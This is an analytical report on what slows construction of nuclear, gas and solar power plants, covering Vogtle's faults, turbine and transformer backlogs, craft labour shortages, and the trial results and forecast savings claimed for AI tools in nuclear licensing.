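Of the five repairs on the list, only the cheapest was delaying the plant's forecast opening. Together they had cost less than $10 million, on a project that cost more than $30 billion, so an analyst who looked only at spending would have missed them.

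Better use of existing information would have prevented several faults. The electronic drives for the coolant pumps at the Chinese AP1000s had needed a software update. Southern Nuclear, Westinghouse and the drives' manufacturer, Siemens, all had staff in China at the time and recorded the lesson, but none of them added it to Vogtle's start-up procedures, and the drives malfunctioned there too. Current AI systems can easily compare a list of lessons with a set of procedures. Westinghouse has since developed an AI planning tool for the AP1000, though it is meant for construction schedules.

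The condensate pumps return water from the turbine to the steam generators. During a test of these pumps in December 2019, water slammed through the pipes hard enough to shake the turbine building, but nobody filed a report. Engineers later found two broken pipe supports and blamed the damage on construction work. The slamming recurred on three consecutive days in November 2020. Crews had trouble filling the pipes and venting the air, and the test procedure did not deal with this properly. Repairs involved pipes, supports, valves and pumps. An AI that monitored vibration sensors could have raised the alarm after the first test, though this would have helped only if managers had acted on it.

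Sealing the gaps around cables and pipes was a simpler case of poor sequencing. Crews should seal the gaps in a wall only after everything that passes through it is in place. By late April 2021, crews at Unit 3 had reopened 211 seals, partly because designs changed or extra cables had to go through. A planner with an accurate list of pending changes could have told crews to wait.

Other faults required better workmanship or better parts. Reuters Events reports that between 40% and 80% of tested components failed at different periods, partly because of bad wiring, missing components and poor welds. AI could check photographs or ultrasonic scans of each weld the same day, so that workers could grind out and redo a bad one while the module was still open. At Vogtle, workers had to drain the pool before they could repair bad welds, and fuel deliveries stopped because there was nowhere to put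 the fuel.

Vogtle also struggled to keep skilled workers. As managers moved experienced electricians from Unit 3 to Unit 4, about half quit. The monitors expected the replacements to need closer supervision and to cause more rework. AI guidance might help inexperienced electricians make fewer mistakes, but Southern Nuclear would still have to hire and train them.

Unrealistic schedules contributed to all of these problems, and Roetger and Jacobs blamed them for much of the poor quality. Under pressure to meet impossible dates, managers imposed long hours and had crews hand over systems in parts so that testing could start. Crews made mistakes as a result, and fixing them took up hours needed for new work. AI planners could break this cycle by giving managers credible dates, but they could make it worse if managers used them to justify even tighter schedules.

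No source divides Vogtle's seven-year delay among these causes. The closest estimate is a model by Forsyth and colleagues, in which design and management errors caused 28% of the lost time, suppliers 40%, construction contractors 19% and the regulator 13%. The regulator's share comes largely from assuming that rule changes caused all the rework due to unfinished designs. That assumption was more plausible in the 1980s; at Vogtle, more of this rework would be the designers' fault. Based on these estimates, better design, checking and planning could plausibly prevent around a third of the delay on a badly run project, and more if the same methods helped suppliers deliver on time.

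### Starting up a reactor

Commissioning is the last chance to find faults. The tests can't be shortened much, but at Vogtle they took much less time than the gaps between them.

Crews first test the containment vessel for strength and leaks. They then install the reactor vessel head and run water through the safety systems to confirm that pipes and valves work as designed, according to Georgia Power's description of Unit 3. The cold hydrostatic test follows, which Unit 4 finished in December 2022, according to S&P Global. The leak test has a minimum duration set by physics, because the air inside the huge vessel must settle to a steady temperature before small pressure losses can reliably indicate a leak.

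Hot functional tests come next. Before the reactor is fuelled, the four coolant pumps heat the water by friction, and operators stop at set temperatures to measure how far pipes expand and how much they vibrate. They also practise controlling the pressure and use the steam to spin the main turbine at 1,800 revolutions a minute. Thick steel has to warm slowly to avoid damaging stresses, so software can't speed up the heating much. Unit 4's tests took 42 days, from 20 March to 1 May 2023, against a planned 46. Unit 3's had made little progress after 38 days, because pumps leaked, instruments failed and crews had not finished or set up some systems.

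Before operators may load fuel, the company must complete nearly all the remaining construction, finish testing individual systems, and document that the plant meets every acceptance criterion in its licence. In May 2021, Unit 3 still had more than 1,100 construction work packages to close, 517 test activities to perform and 207 acceptance criteria to submit. The company allowed 69 days after the hot tests for all this, including 17 for the NRC's final review.

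The gap on Unit 4 was 108 days. The NRC gave its approval on 28 July 2023, about a week after the company made its final submission, so a faster regulator could have saved only a few days at that point. AI might save more by assembling the evidence as crews complete each system.

Operators took only two days, from 17 to 19 August, to load 157 fuel assemblies into the reactor. They then had to bring the plant back to working temperature and test it again with fuel inside before starting a chain reaction. The reaction was due to start in December, but NucNet reports that a motor failed in one of the coolant pumps, and it did not start until 14 February 2024. A malfunction in the cooling system further delayed commercial operation, according to The Current's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 passes first step in startup* (2024).

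A test reactor may only have to reach this point, but a power reactor must still show that it can run at full output. Operators raise the power in steps and test the plant at each one. At Unit 3, the steps were 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. One test suddenly cuts the electrical load to check that the plant stays stable, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Unit 3 passed it. The unit took 26 days from its first chain reaction to its first power for the grid, another 58 to reach full power, and another 63, including a maintenance shutdown, to enter commercial operation.

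Unit 4 took about thirteen months from the start of hot tests to commercial operation. The hot tests, fuel loading and rise to full power took about four months. The other nine months included some necessary work, such as heating and testing the plant with fuel inside, as well as unfinished construction and the pump repair. Perfect preparation would therefore have saved Unit 4 less than nine months. Four months is a reasonable minimum for these steps on a large reactor of this type, unless regulators drop some of them.

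### Starting up gas and solar plants

A combined-cycle plant needs far fewer approvals, and schedules normally allow two to four months for commissioning. Crews first pressure-test the boiler and flush the oil and water pipes, often with chemicals that remove rust and grease. They then fire the gas turbine for the first time, bring it up to speed without load, and check its vibration and emergency shutdown before connecting it to the grid.

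The gas turbine's exhaust now heats the boiler to make steam. Crews blow the steam through the pipes at high speed and out through a temporary exhaust, to remove scale and scraps of metal that would damage the steam turbine. They place a polished metal plate in the flow and repeat the blows until the plate comes out almost unmarked. The pipes often have to cool between rounds, because shrinking and expanding loosens the debris. Cleaner welding and storage months earlier can reduce the number of rounds.

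After workers remove the temporary pipes, operators start the steam turbine and tune the gas turbine. Tuning means adjusting the mix of fuel and air at several power levels until the flame is stable and emissions are within limits. Software already automates some of this. A performance run then measures output and fuel use, and the contract usually requires a further period of uninterrupted operation. AI can't shorten a run whose length the contract sets, but it might reduce the risk of a fault that forces operators to start the run again. The longest waits usually happen because parts have failed or a manufacturer's specialist is busy at another plant.

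Solar farms have no equivalent of a slow heating test. Electricians check each string of panels for correct polarity, voltage and insulation, and then switch on the inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid. Thermal cameras help them find bad connections, and AI can already sort the images. Only the output tests have a physical limit on their speed, because they need enough steady sunshine, and in winter the wait for it may last days or weeks.

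The grid connection is less predictable. The utility has to energise the substation and confirm that the farm responds correctly to changes in voltage and frequency. If the utility's upgrades are late, a finished farm sits idle, as the one in New Mexico may have done.

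## Order books and labour surveys

Turbine makers had more factory capacity than orders for much of the past decade, so records of finished gas plants mostly come from years when equipment was easy to get. Order books better indicate how long a developer will wait now. They also show whether the delay comes from work that AI might speed up or from a shortage of factories.

### The queue for gas turbines

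GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines. The consultant Mark Nelson told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient models.

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of turbines that customers had ordered or reserved but not yet received, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2026). The company had reported 62 gigawatts the previous autumn (GE Vernova, 2025).

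Firm orders make up 53 of the 116 gigawatts in GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog, or less than half. The other 63 are slot reservations, which give customers a place in the production schedule before they order (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). During the quarter the company signed 20 gigawatts of new agreements and shipped 3. By July it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026).

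The queue kept growing in the autumn, though perhaps more slowly. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the third-quarter results, reports that GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 gigawatts between January and September and now expects a backlog of at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from the 125 it expected in July. The nine-month total averages about 17 gigawatts a quarter, a little below the spring's pace, and Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also describes a slowdown. Even so, customers were signing up for turbines more than three times as fast as the company could make them.

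Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts at the end of June, after booking 15 and shipping 6 in three months. Its executives quoted lead times of "three years or more" (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives Mitsubishi's backlog as both 32 and 35 gigawatts. The lower figure is up from 23 gigawatts in 2025.

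| Maker | Backlog, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Backlog divided by output | What the company tells buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including 63 GW of reservations | 20 GW, from the third quarter of 2026 | 5.8 years | Reserving slots for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW | 4.3 to 4.6 years | Three years or more |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | — | — | — |

### Why estimates of the wait differ

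The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has put turbine lead times at about six years, twice Siemens Energy's minimum. Both figures can be right for somebody.

GE Vernova's firm orders and reservations together equal nearly six years of its current output, and the firm orders alone equal 2.7 years. The actual queue is somewhere between the two, because some customers with reservations will drop out. But many are serious, as customers converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter.

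The simple division also leaves out GE Vernova's plans to increase production to 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If the company makes 20 gigawatts a year before 2028 and 27 in 2029, it would deliver the last of the 116 gigawatts around March 2031, about 4.7 years after the end of June 2026. That roughly fits chief executive Strazik's statement to analysts in July that the company had already contracted more than half of its 2031 output.

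This estimate depends on factories reaching their targets. In January, GE Vernova was aiming for a capacity of about 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026), but it shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, a rate of only 12 gigawatts a year. Shipments can vary, so one quarter is weak evidence of the annual rate.

Siemens Energy, by contrast, quotes a shorter wait than its backlog implies. One reason may be that it shipped 6 gigawatts in the June quarter, a rate of 24 a year, which would clear the backlog in just under three years. Another may be that orders aren't filled strictly in sequence. A utility that orders a turbine now for a plant due in 2032 doesn't hold up a customer who wants one in 2029. Waits also differ by model, and Siemens Energy has expanded its capacity to make medium-sized turbines.

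A buyer who needs a large, efficient turbine from GE Vernova should therefore plan on four to five years, while one who can accept whatever Siemens Energy has available might wait three. But "three years or more" sets no upper limit, and a company trying to win orders has reason to emphasise the earliest date.

### The queue and the time to make one turbine

Making a large turbine takes about one to two years, including the wait for its biggest castings and forgings. Before demand surged, buyers often received a turbine about two years after ordering it. So in a wait of nearly five years, roughly three or more years pass before the factory does much work on the buyer's turbine.

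The wait for the last customer in the queue depends more on how much turbine capacity the factory completes each year than on how long each turbine takes to make. If a factory completes 20 gigawatts a year and has 100 gigawatts on order, the last customer waits five years. If engineers cut the time to make each turbine from 18 months to 12 without raising annual output, the factory would start the last turbine six months later and the customer would still wait five years.

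Building turbines faster often raises output, because each turbine occupies machines and floor space for less time. An AI system with access to factory data could continuously look for steps to shorten or rearrange.

Under GE Vernova's plan, as above, the customer last in line at the end of June 2026 gets a turbine around March 2031. If AI raised output 25% above plan from the start of 2028, the turbine would arrive around August 2030, seven months sooner. If AI doubled output from the same date, the turbine would arrive around September 2029, a year and a half sooner. The gain is modest even with doubled output because the first year and a half of the wait passes before 2028, and the factories still have to fill the orders ahead of it.

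### What limits the factories

The hardest parts to make are those nearest the flame. The gas entering a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades, so manufacturers make the blades from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with fine cooling channels inside. Foundries cast them in ceramic moulds in vacuum furnaces and have to scrap many of the castings. Only a few foundries can do this at scale, and they also supply jet engine makers. The rotor needs large forged discs with almost no internal flaws, which come from another small group of suppliers.

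Turbine makers control only part of this chain. They can buy machine tools for their own workshops, but if the foundry can't supply more blades, the new machines stand idle. The makers also need machinists, welders and inspectors with experience of these parts.

GE Vernova's expansion shows how fast a well-funded company can grow when demand is strong. Utility Dive reported that the company had added hundreds of factory workers and machines by October 2025. By mid-2026 it had installed about 325 new machines and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Most of this equipment went into existing buildings, and Strazik expects much of the capacity for the 30-gigawatt target to fit there too. The company still plans to take about four years to raise output by half.

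Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add another 15. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. Smaller manufacturers are also taking advantage of the shortage. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes the Italian company Ansaldo Energia's return to the United States, and ServerNews reported that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility overtook Siemens Energy in the number of American turbine orders. New suppliers shorten the queue, but they too need blades and forgings.

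The companies could probably expand faster if they were surer of future sales. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said GE Vernova's planned expansion to 30 gigawatts will depend on firming up future orders. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, cautioned that doubling capacity didn't mean the company was immediately seeking twice as many orders. The companies' caution makes sense after a decade of overcapacity. A foundry built for the AI boom would take many years to pay for itself, and its owner would still have debt to repay if orders fell in 2032.

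Siemens Energy's executives said in November that demand for gas turbines could stay high through 2035, according to Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*. They also said that several industries were driving the growth, which would reduce the damage if data centre orders fell.

### What AI could do for a factory

Optimists argue that turbine factories have many problems of the kind AI is good at solving. An AI system could schedule machine tools, predict which supplier will be late, find the cause of defects, and guide new workers through unfamiliar tasks. Forethought's estimate of a tenfold rise in output from AI-instructed workers depends on similar improvements throughout the economy.

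Better yields could help most at the foundries. If a hypothetical foundry scraps 30 of every 100 blades and AI helps cut that to 15, the same furnaces produce 21% more usable blades. Turbine output would then rise by up to 21% if blades were the scarcest part. If forged discs were scarcer, the extra blades would go into storage. An AI working across the whole supply chain could find the next scarce part sooner than separate companies would, but those companies would have to agree to share their data and follow its plan.

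AI can also speed up the design of a new factory, but the factory still needs buildings, furnaces, presses and machine tools, whose suppliers have order backlogs of their own. New capacity therefore takes years to arrive even if the design takes only a week. Until robots can build and install the machines too, AI would probably raise the output of existing factories by tens of percent fairly quickly, with much larger increases only after new factories are built. This estimate is a judgement, because no turbine maker has published a trial of AI-directed production. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova is investing in AI to automate its business processes, but the benefit the company expects is a higher profit margin.

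The lack of firm orders is a different kind of obstacle, because a rich AI company could remove it with money. If the company promised to buy ten years of a new foundry's output, or paid for the furnaces itself, the foundry's owner would no longer bear the risk of a slump in demand. More turbines would then be built, but this would still take several years, so a company that expects to need the power in 2031 would have to sign in 2026 or 2027.

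### Transformers and reactor forgings

Almost every power plant that feeds a grid needs large transformers to raise the voltage. In 2025 Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a generator to the grid. These waits of about two and a half to three years are shorter than those for many gas turbines but long enough to delay a solar farm. Manufacturers build these transformers largely to order. Workers wind the copper coils partly by hand, and the insulation has to dry in a vacuum oven before testing. The cores need a special steel that few mills make.

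Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. Standard designs might help sooner, since a factory could make the same model repeatedly and a developer whose project stalled could sell its transformer to another developer. AI could help utilities agree on such designs, but the main obstacle is that each utility has its own specifications and little reason to change them.

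Large reactors depend on even fewer suppliers. A pressure vessel is made of thick steel rings. Forging them takes a press of around 14,000 tonnes or more and ingots that can weigh several hundred tonnes. Plants in Japan, China, South Korea and Russia can make the largest pieces, but no plant in the United States can. Forging, heat treatment, machining, welding and inspection together take several years.

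The wait for a reactor vessel need not delay a single American reactor. Site preparation and licensing take years, and crews install the vessel well after first concrete, so a developer who orders early enough can have it ready in time. Limited forging capacity matters more for anyone who wants to start twenty large reactors at once. AI could reduce the number of rejected forgings, but adding heavy presses would be difficult because they are rare machines that need foundations several storeys deep.

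### Craft labour

Construction workers, like equipment, are in short supply. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America and the training organisation NCCER, 92% of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers. Some 45% said labour shortages, their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects.

These numbers deserve some scepticism. The trade association that ran the survey lobbies for training money and work visas. A firm may also have trouble hiring because it pays too little. The survey covers construction in general, including schools and offices. The figure for delays is more informative than the one for hiring, but it doesn't show how long the delays were or whether they affected the critical path.

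Official statistics are more neutral, but they do not measure a shortage. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year between 2024 and 2034, mostly because people will retire or change jobs. It expects the number of jobs to grow by 9% over that period, much faster than the average occupation. The openings figure shows how many electricians the country has to train to replace those who leave and fill the new jobs.

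Most American electricians and pipefitters complete an apprenticeship of four or five years, which combines classes with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. A welder can learn the basics in months but must pass tests on particular materials and joints before working on high-pressure pipes, and a nuclear site needs welders who can pass them consistently. An apprentice who started in December 2026 would typically qualify in 2030 or 2031, about when a turbine reserved now would arrive.

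AI guidance might make beginners productive much sooner. Apprentices already work on sites while they learn, and an AI watching through a camera could catch a wrong connection before a supervisor inspected it. It could also divide jobs so that experienced electricians did only the difficult parts. This would help most on solar farms, where new workers can learn repetitive tasks in days or weeks. It would help less in licensed trades, because state rules set the hours of experience required for a license and often the ratio of apprentices to qualified workers.

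Labour is also more flexible than factory capacity. Crews can work longer hours for a while, retired workers may return for higher pay, and electricians can switch from building offices to building power plants. If AI puts office workers out of work, more people might take up a trade. Labour is a tighter constraint for reactors than for gas plants because a reactor needs thousands of workers for years, many with special qualifications. The Vogtle nuclear project, for example, struggled to keep its electricians.

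The Idaho formula that Forsyth and colleagues used would suggest that a worker shortage adds fairly little time to a reactor project. But the formula assumes that managers can add crews when the work grows, and they couldn't do that in a severe shortage.

### Paying to move up the queue

A developer with enough money can often avoid the normal wait. It can buy a reserved slot from a company whose project has stalled, buy the whole project, or offer the manufacturer more for a slot that another customer has cancelled.

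AI companies have an unusually strong reason to pay extra for faster construction. A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs tens of billions of dollars, mostly for chips that lose value quickly, while a gas plant to power it costs perhaps two or three billion. Paying double for the plant would raise the total by less than a tenth, and could cost less than leaving the chips idle for a year.

Prices suggest that many buyers have made the same calculation. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Data centre operators make up about 20% of its roughly 100 gas equipment customers, though their share of gigawatts may differ.

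There is also some evidence that AI companies are displacing other buyers. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said a lot of capacity had been going to data centres and the United States, and that many other buyers had put off decisions as a result. In the short run, each turbine an AI company obtains this way is one that a utility or a factory owner doesn't get.

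The effect is less clear over several years, since high prices give manufacturers money and a reason to expand. GE Vernova raised its targets as orders grew, and some of the turbines built in 2030 will exist because AI companies were willing to pay so much in 2026.

A leading AI project can probably pay to skip the queue for its next campus, but would find it much harder to do so while growing tenfold. A 1.2-gigawatt campus like Stargate's in Abilene would take about three weeks of GE Vernova's output. A project that wanted 10 gigawatts in one year would need half of that company's annual production, or more than a quarter of what GE Vernova and Siemens Energy make together. It would have to outbid dozens of customers with signed contracts, including national utilities whose governments might object.

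### Equipment that buyers use instead

Developers who can't get a large turbine have several alternatives, and most of them burn more fuel or cost more for the same output.

Small gas turbines are the closest substitute. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines, are compact and start quickly. Utility Dive described them in 2025 as a short-term choice for customers in a hurry, and GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026. Twenty20 Energy, which develops power for data centres, ordered ten older-style 28.3-megawatt industrial turbines from Baker Hughes, with the first deliveries due in 2027, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers*. The ten can support up to 250 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about forty.

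Small industrial turbines of this kind turn less than a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, while the best combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of it. The buyer therefore burns about twice as much gas for the same power and needs a larger pipeline connection. Aeroderivative turbines are more efficient, but their blades come from some of the same foundries that supply large turbines and airliners, so a rush to buy them may lengthen the wait for those parts. Truck-mounted turbines, which xAI rented for Memphis, are even quicker to install but limited in number.

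Gas engines work like very large car engines and produce about 2 to 20 megawatts each. They are more efficient than the smallest turbines and come from different factories, so they are useful when turbine parts are scarce. A large campus needs dozens or hundreds of them and enough staff to maintain them all, but losing one has little effect, and the owner can start using the first engines while crews install the rest.

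Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They are made in factories, and crews can set them down in rows on site. They emit little local air pollution, which may make permits easier to get. Strazik has said that both fuel cells and mobile generators cost customers more. He sells turbines, so he has an interest in the comparison, but buyers mostly choose these options for speed.

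Developers can also buy a turbine from a closed plant and have it overhauled, or buy one that another company ordered but never installed. The American company ProEnergy converts the cores of retired airliner engines into generators of about 48 megawatts. All of these machines can be running before a newly ordered turbine would arrive, but the supply of suitable ones is limited and the best sell first. AI could help by searching records of idle equipment around the world and checking whether a particular machine would suit a site, which is slow work for people.

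A developer can also avoid using a gas turbine by burning gas in a boiler and using the steam to drive a steam turbine. Most power plants worked this way before combined-cycle plants became common. In late 2025 the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox agreed to supply four 300-megawatt plants of this type to Applied Digital, a data centre company, with start-up planned for 2028. Such plants don't need the single-crystal blades that are in short supply, but they are less efficient than combined-cycle plants and require more craft labour for pipework and welding on site.

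Solar panels with batteries avoid the need for gas equipment, and factories can make far more panels than the world installs. The main difficulty is scale, because a panel in a sunny place averages only about a quarter of its maximum output. Supplying a steady gigawatt therefore takes at least four gigawatts of panels, enough batteries to last the night, and extra capacity or backup generators for cloudy weeks. The panels alone would cover around 100 square kilometres. An AI company could reduce the backup it needs by running less computing when power was short, but this would leave expensive chips idle.

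For solar, the scarce inputs are land, permits, crews and sometimes transformers. If a solar farm supplies a data centre next door and neither has a grid connection, the developer can skip the grid queue and many of the high-voltage transformers. Each month saved through better planning and faster installation would then bring the opening date forward by almost a month. The same improvements to site work would save much less time at a combined-cycle plant whose turbine is due in 2031.

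## Trials of AI on design and permit documents

Before a developer may pour structural concrete for an American reactor, it has to write an application thousands of pages long and wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review it. Language models, AI systems that read and write text, can already do part of this work. Companies and government laboratories have been testing them since 2025. Most of the savings they report are forecasts, and none of the trials followed a complete application from first draft to permit.

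### Writing and reviewing an application

An applicant's engineers design the plant and calculate how it would behave in accidents, such as a pump failure or a leak of coolant. They support the calculations with laboratory tests and argue in the safety analysis report that the plant would be safe. A separate environmental report covers the effects on water, wildlife and neighbours.

The NRC first checks that the application is complete enough to review. Specialists in fields such as reactor physics, structures and heat flow then examine different chapters at the same time. They write up their findings in three stages, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a paper for the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The draft safety evaluation may leave large questions open, the advanced version leaves only minor ones, and the commissioners base their decision on the final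 version. Managers, lawyers and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also review the findings. The law then requires a hearing, even if nobody opposes the reactor.

When reviewers find something missing or unclear, they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. A staff member drafts the question, managers approve it, the applicant's engineers prepare an answer, and the question and answer go on the official record. One round typically takes 60 to 90 days, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Argonne and Idaho national laboratories. When the American company NuScale applied for approval of its small reactor design, the NRC asked over 4,000 questions. NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application.

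NuScale caused some of that itself by redesigning valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, so the NRC had to go over parts of the design again. The two sides also spent time debating which accidents were "credible", a term nobody had clearly defined.

An applicant could use a language model to draft chapters, find gaps before the NRC does, and update every affected page when an engineer changes a valve. NRC staff could use one to look up how the agency handled a similar question before, or to draft their own questions. The two sides could also let their AI systems exchange routine questions and answers directly, as the Argonne group proposes.

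### Everstar's chapter in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test of Gordian, an AI tool made by the American start-up Everstar. The tool took one day to turn an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page document in the NRC's format. The department said a team would typically need four to six weeks, but it did not report having a human team do the same conversion for comparison.

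The 208 pages were only chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). A full application for a small reactor from the start-up Aalo would run to 2,000 to 3,000 pages, according to Microsoft's *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026). If the gas-cooled reactor's application was about as long, the chapter made up 7% to 10% of it.

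Gordian's task was also easier than the one an applicant's engineers normally face, because experts had already done the safety analysis. The tool worked from three of their documents: the preliminary analysis of this reactor, one for the Idaho laboratory's whole site, and one for a microreactor test programme. It could also search federal regulations and the NRC's public library. Experts had written step-by-step instructions that specified what each section had to contain and required a citation for every statement. The test therefore measured how fast AI can reorganise a safety argument that people have already made, which is a much shorter task than making the argument.

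A subject-matter expert who reviewed the document called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first full draft that colleagues then correct. The tool had flagged gaps and inconsistencies in its sources, but it had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose operators normally keep a reactor's coolant between 650 and 700°C, and the design is safe up to 800°C. If a report gave 800°C as the top of the normal range, the plant could run with no safety margin. If it gave 700°C as the safety limit, any small drift above the normal range would count as a violation. The department did not report how many such errors the expert found, so we can't tell how long it would take to correct the draft.

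Different teams can write most chapters in parallel, so cutting the time for each chapter from six weeks to one day might make the application ready only about six weeks sooner, minus the time for corrections. The saving would be larger if some chapters had to wait for others. The department also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which estimated that the time for both preparing and reviewing documents could fall by up to 50%.

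In the next phase, the team plans to use approved safety documents from willing companies. It also plans to build a system for scoring the tool's performance and an AI reviewer that compares drafts with NRC guidance.

### Aalo's 92%

Aalo, which is building a small test reactor, uses Microsoft's permitting software to draft applications. In March 2026 Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to offer AI tools for permitting, designing, building and running nuclear plants. It said Aalo had already reduced the permitting process by 92% and was saving an estimated $80 million a year. Axios' *The race to build new nuclear reactors — fast* reported both figures as results Aalo had achieved.

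Aalo's 92% cut in permitting time and $80 million in annual savings are forecasts. In Microsoft's own customer story, Aalo "anticipates" that permitting will take four months instead of four years. Aalo expects to save the $80 million on licensing engineers once it manufactures hundreds of reactors a year.

Aalo can't reach four months by itself, because the NRC has to review whatever the software writes. The fastest construction permit review in the agency's recent list took ten months. Aalo might get closer to four if the NRC approved its design once and then examined only the site for each new reactor of that design, but that procedural change wouldn't require AI.

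The customer story also makes two smaller claims about present use, that the software drafts the foundation of an application in seconds, marking where information is missing, and that Aalo produces environmental reports 50 times faster, in hours instead of weeks. These claims are plausible, since language models write quickly, but Microsoft reports no error rate, number of documents or time spent on checking. Aalo's earlier announcement, *Aalo Atomics Collaborates With Microsoft to Advance AI-driven Solutions in Nuclear* (Guidroz, 2025), described prize-winning work at a Microsoft hackathon and gave no time savings.

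### AI agents that question each other

The Argonne group proposes a protocol to speed up the slow exchange between applicant and regulator. Each side would run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with access to that side's private files. The agents would exchange messages in fixed formats, and every message would be kept in a shared record. An NRC agent could request a design parameter and get it within minutes. A person would still have to sign anything legally binding, including each formal request for information.

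Dave and colleagues estimate that this would shorten a review from 42 months to 15, or by about 65%. If both sides used AI internally but kept today's formal exchange, the review would take 21 months.

These estimates come from a model. It divides 4,000 questions into four levels of difficulty, works out how long each level takes, and lets the slowest one set the schedule. The slowest level consists of questions about novel methods, and its time in days is

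$$T = \left(c + \frac{n}{b} + p\right) + d\,(c + r + p)$$

The first bracket covers *n* questions that engineers can answer in parallel, and experts can check *b* of those answers in a day. The second covers a chain of *d* questions in which each depends on the last, and experts take *r* days to check each answer. The computing time for physics simulations is *c*, and the time to pass documents between the two organisations is *p*.

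With the protocol, the group sets *c* = 15, *n* = 252, *b* = 3, *p* = 5, *d* = 6 and *r* = 7. That gives 104 + 162 = 266 days, or about nine months. The group adds six months of work before the application, for a total of about 15 months. Without the protocol, *p* is 30 and the total is 21 months. The six-month difference depends entirely on the group's assumption that the protocol would cut each hand-over from 30 days to 5.

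Some of the other inputs are better supported. The researchers used a language model to classify 1,236 documents from NRC files on advanced reactors, and found that 95% faced no outside obstacle, such as missing data from a supplier. But the equations cover only the two AI cases, and the 42-month baseline is the group's reconstruction of a conventional review. In the May 2026 slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compares the same 15 months with NuScale's seven years and $500 million, which makes the saving look larger.

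Work by human experts still takes up much of the modelled schedule. At three answers a day, checking the 252 parallel questions takes 84 days. If the NRC could check only half as many answers a day at every level of difficulty, the same equations would give a total of about 20 months instead of 15. Slower checking is plausible because the agency is losing staff. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) records 357 departures and 72 new hires in the nine months to June 2026.

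Questions and answers are also only part of the work. At the model's assumed average of 89 hours per question, counting both sides, 4,000 questions take about 356,000 hours, or 18% of the 2 million hours that NuScale spent. The rest presumably went into designing, testing, analysing and writing, which a faster exchange wouldn't shorten.

AI agents played both the applicant and the NRC in a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium test loop at Argonne, a much smaller task than reviewing a reactor. In one exchange, the agents settled two rounds of technical questions in under two minutes. In another, the applicant's answers showed that its test reports had not been through an independent quality check, and the NRC agent drafted a formal question for a person to approve. The agents followed the protocol as designed, but the test did not establish whether NRC reviewers would accept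 such answers about a real reactor.

### Faster reviews at the NRC

NRC reviews have become faster. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that AI was helping to shorten them (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

Three months earlier, Sall had said that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC's first generative AI tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI, went into service in August 2025 and answers employees' questions from the agency's own documents. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to research precedents and compare documents, and they have tried AI on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. For 2026, the NRC planned to pilot AI agents and use AI to help check whether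 new applications are complete.

The NRC's web page *Licensing Efficiencies*, updated in December 2025, lists completed reviews and mentions AI only under work in progress. The table gives the page's figures for five reactor applications, with the time savings calculated from them.

| Application | Planned review | Actual safety review | Time saved | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
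| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 months | 18 months | 14% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months | 29% | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months | 5% | 13% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 months | 22 months | 8% | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 months | 18 months | 33% | 11% |

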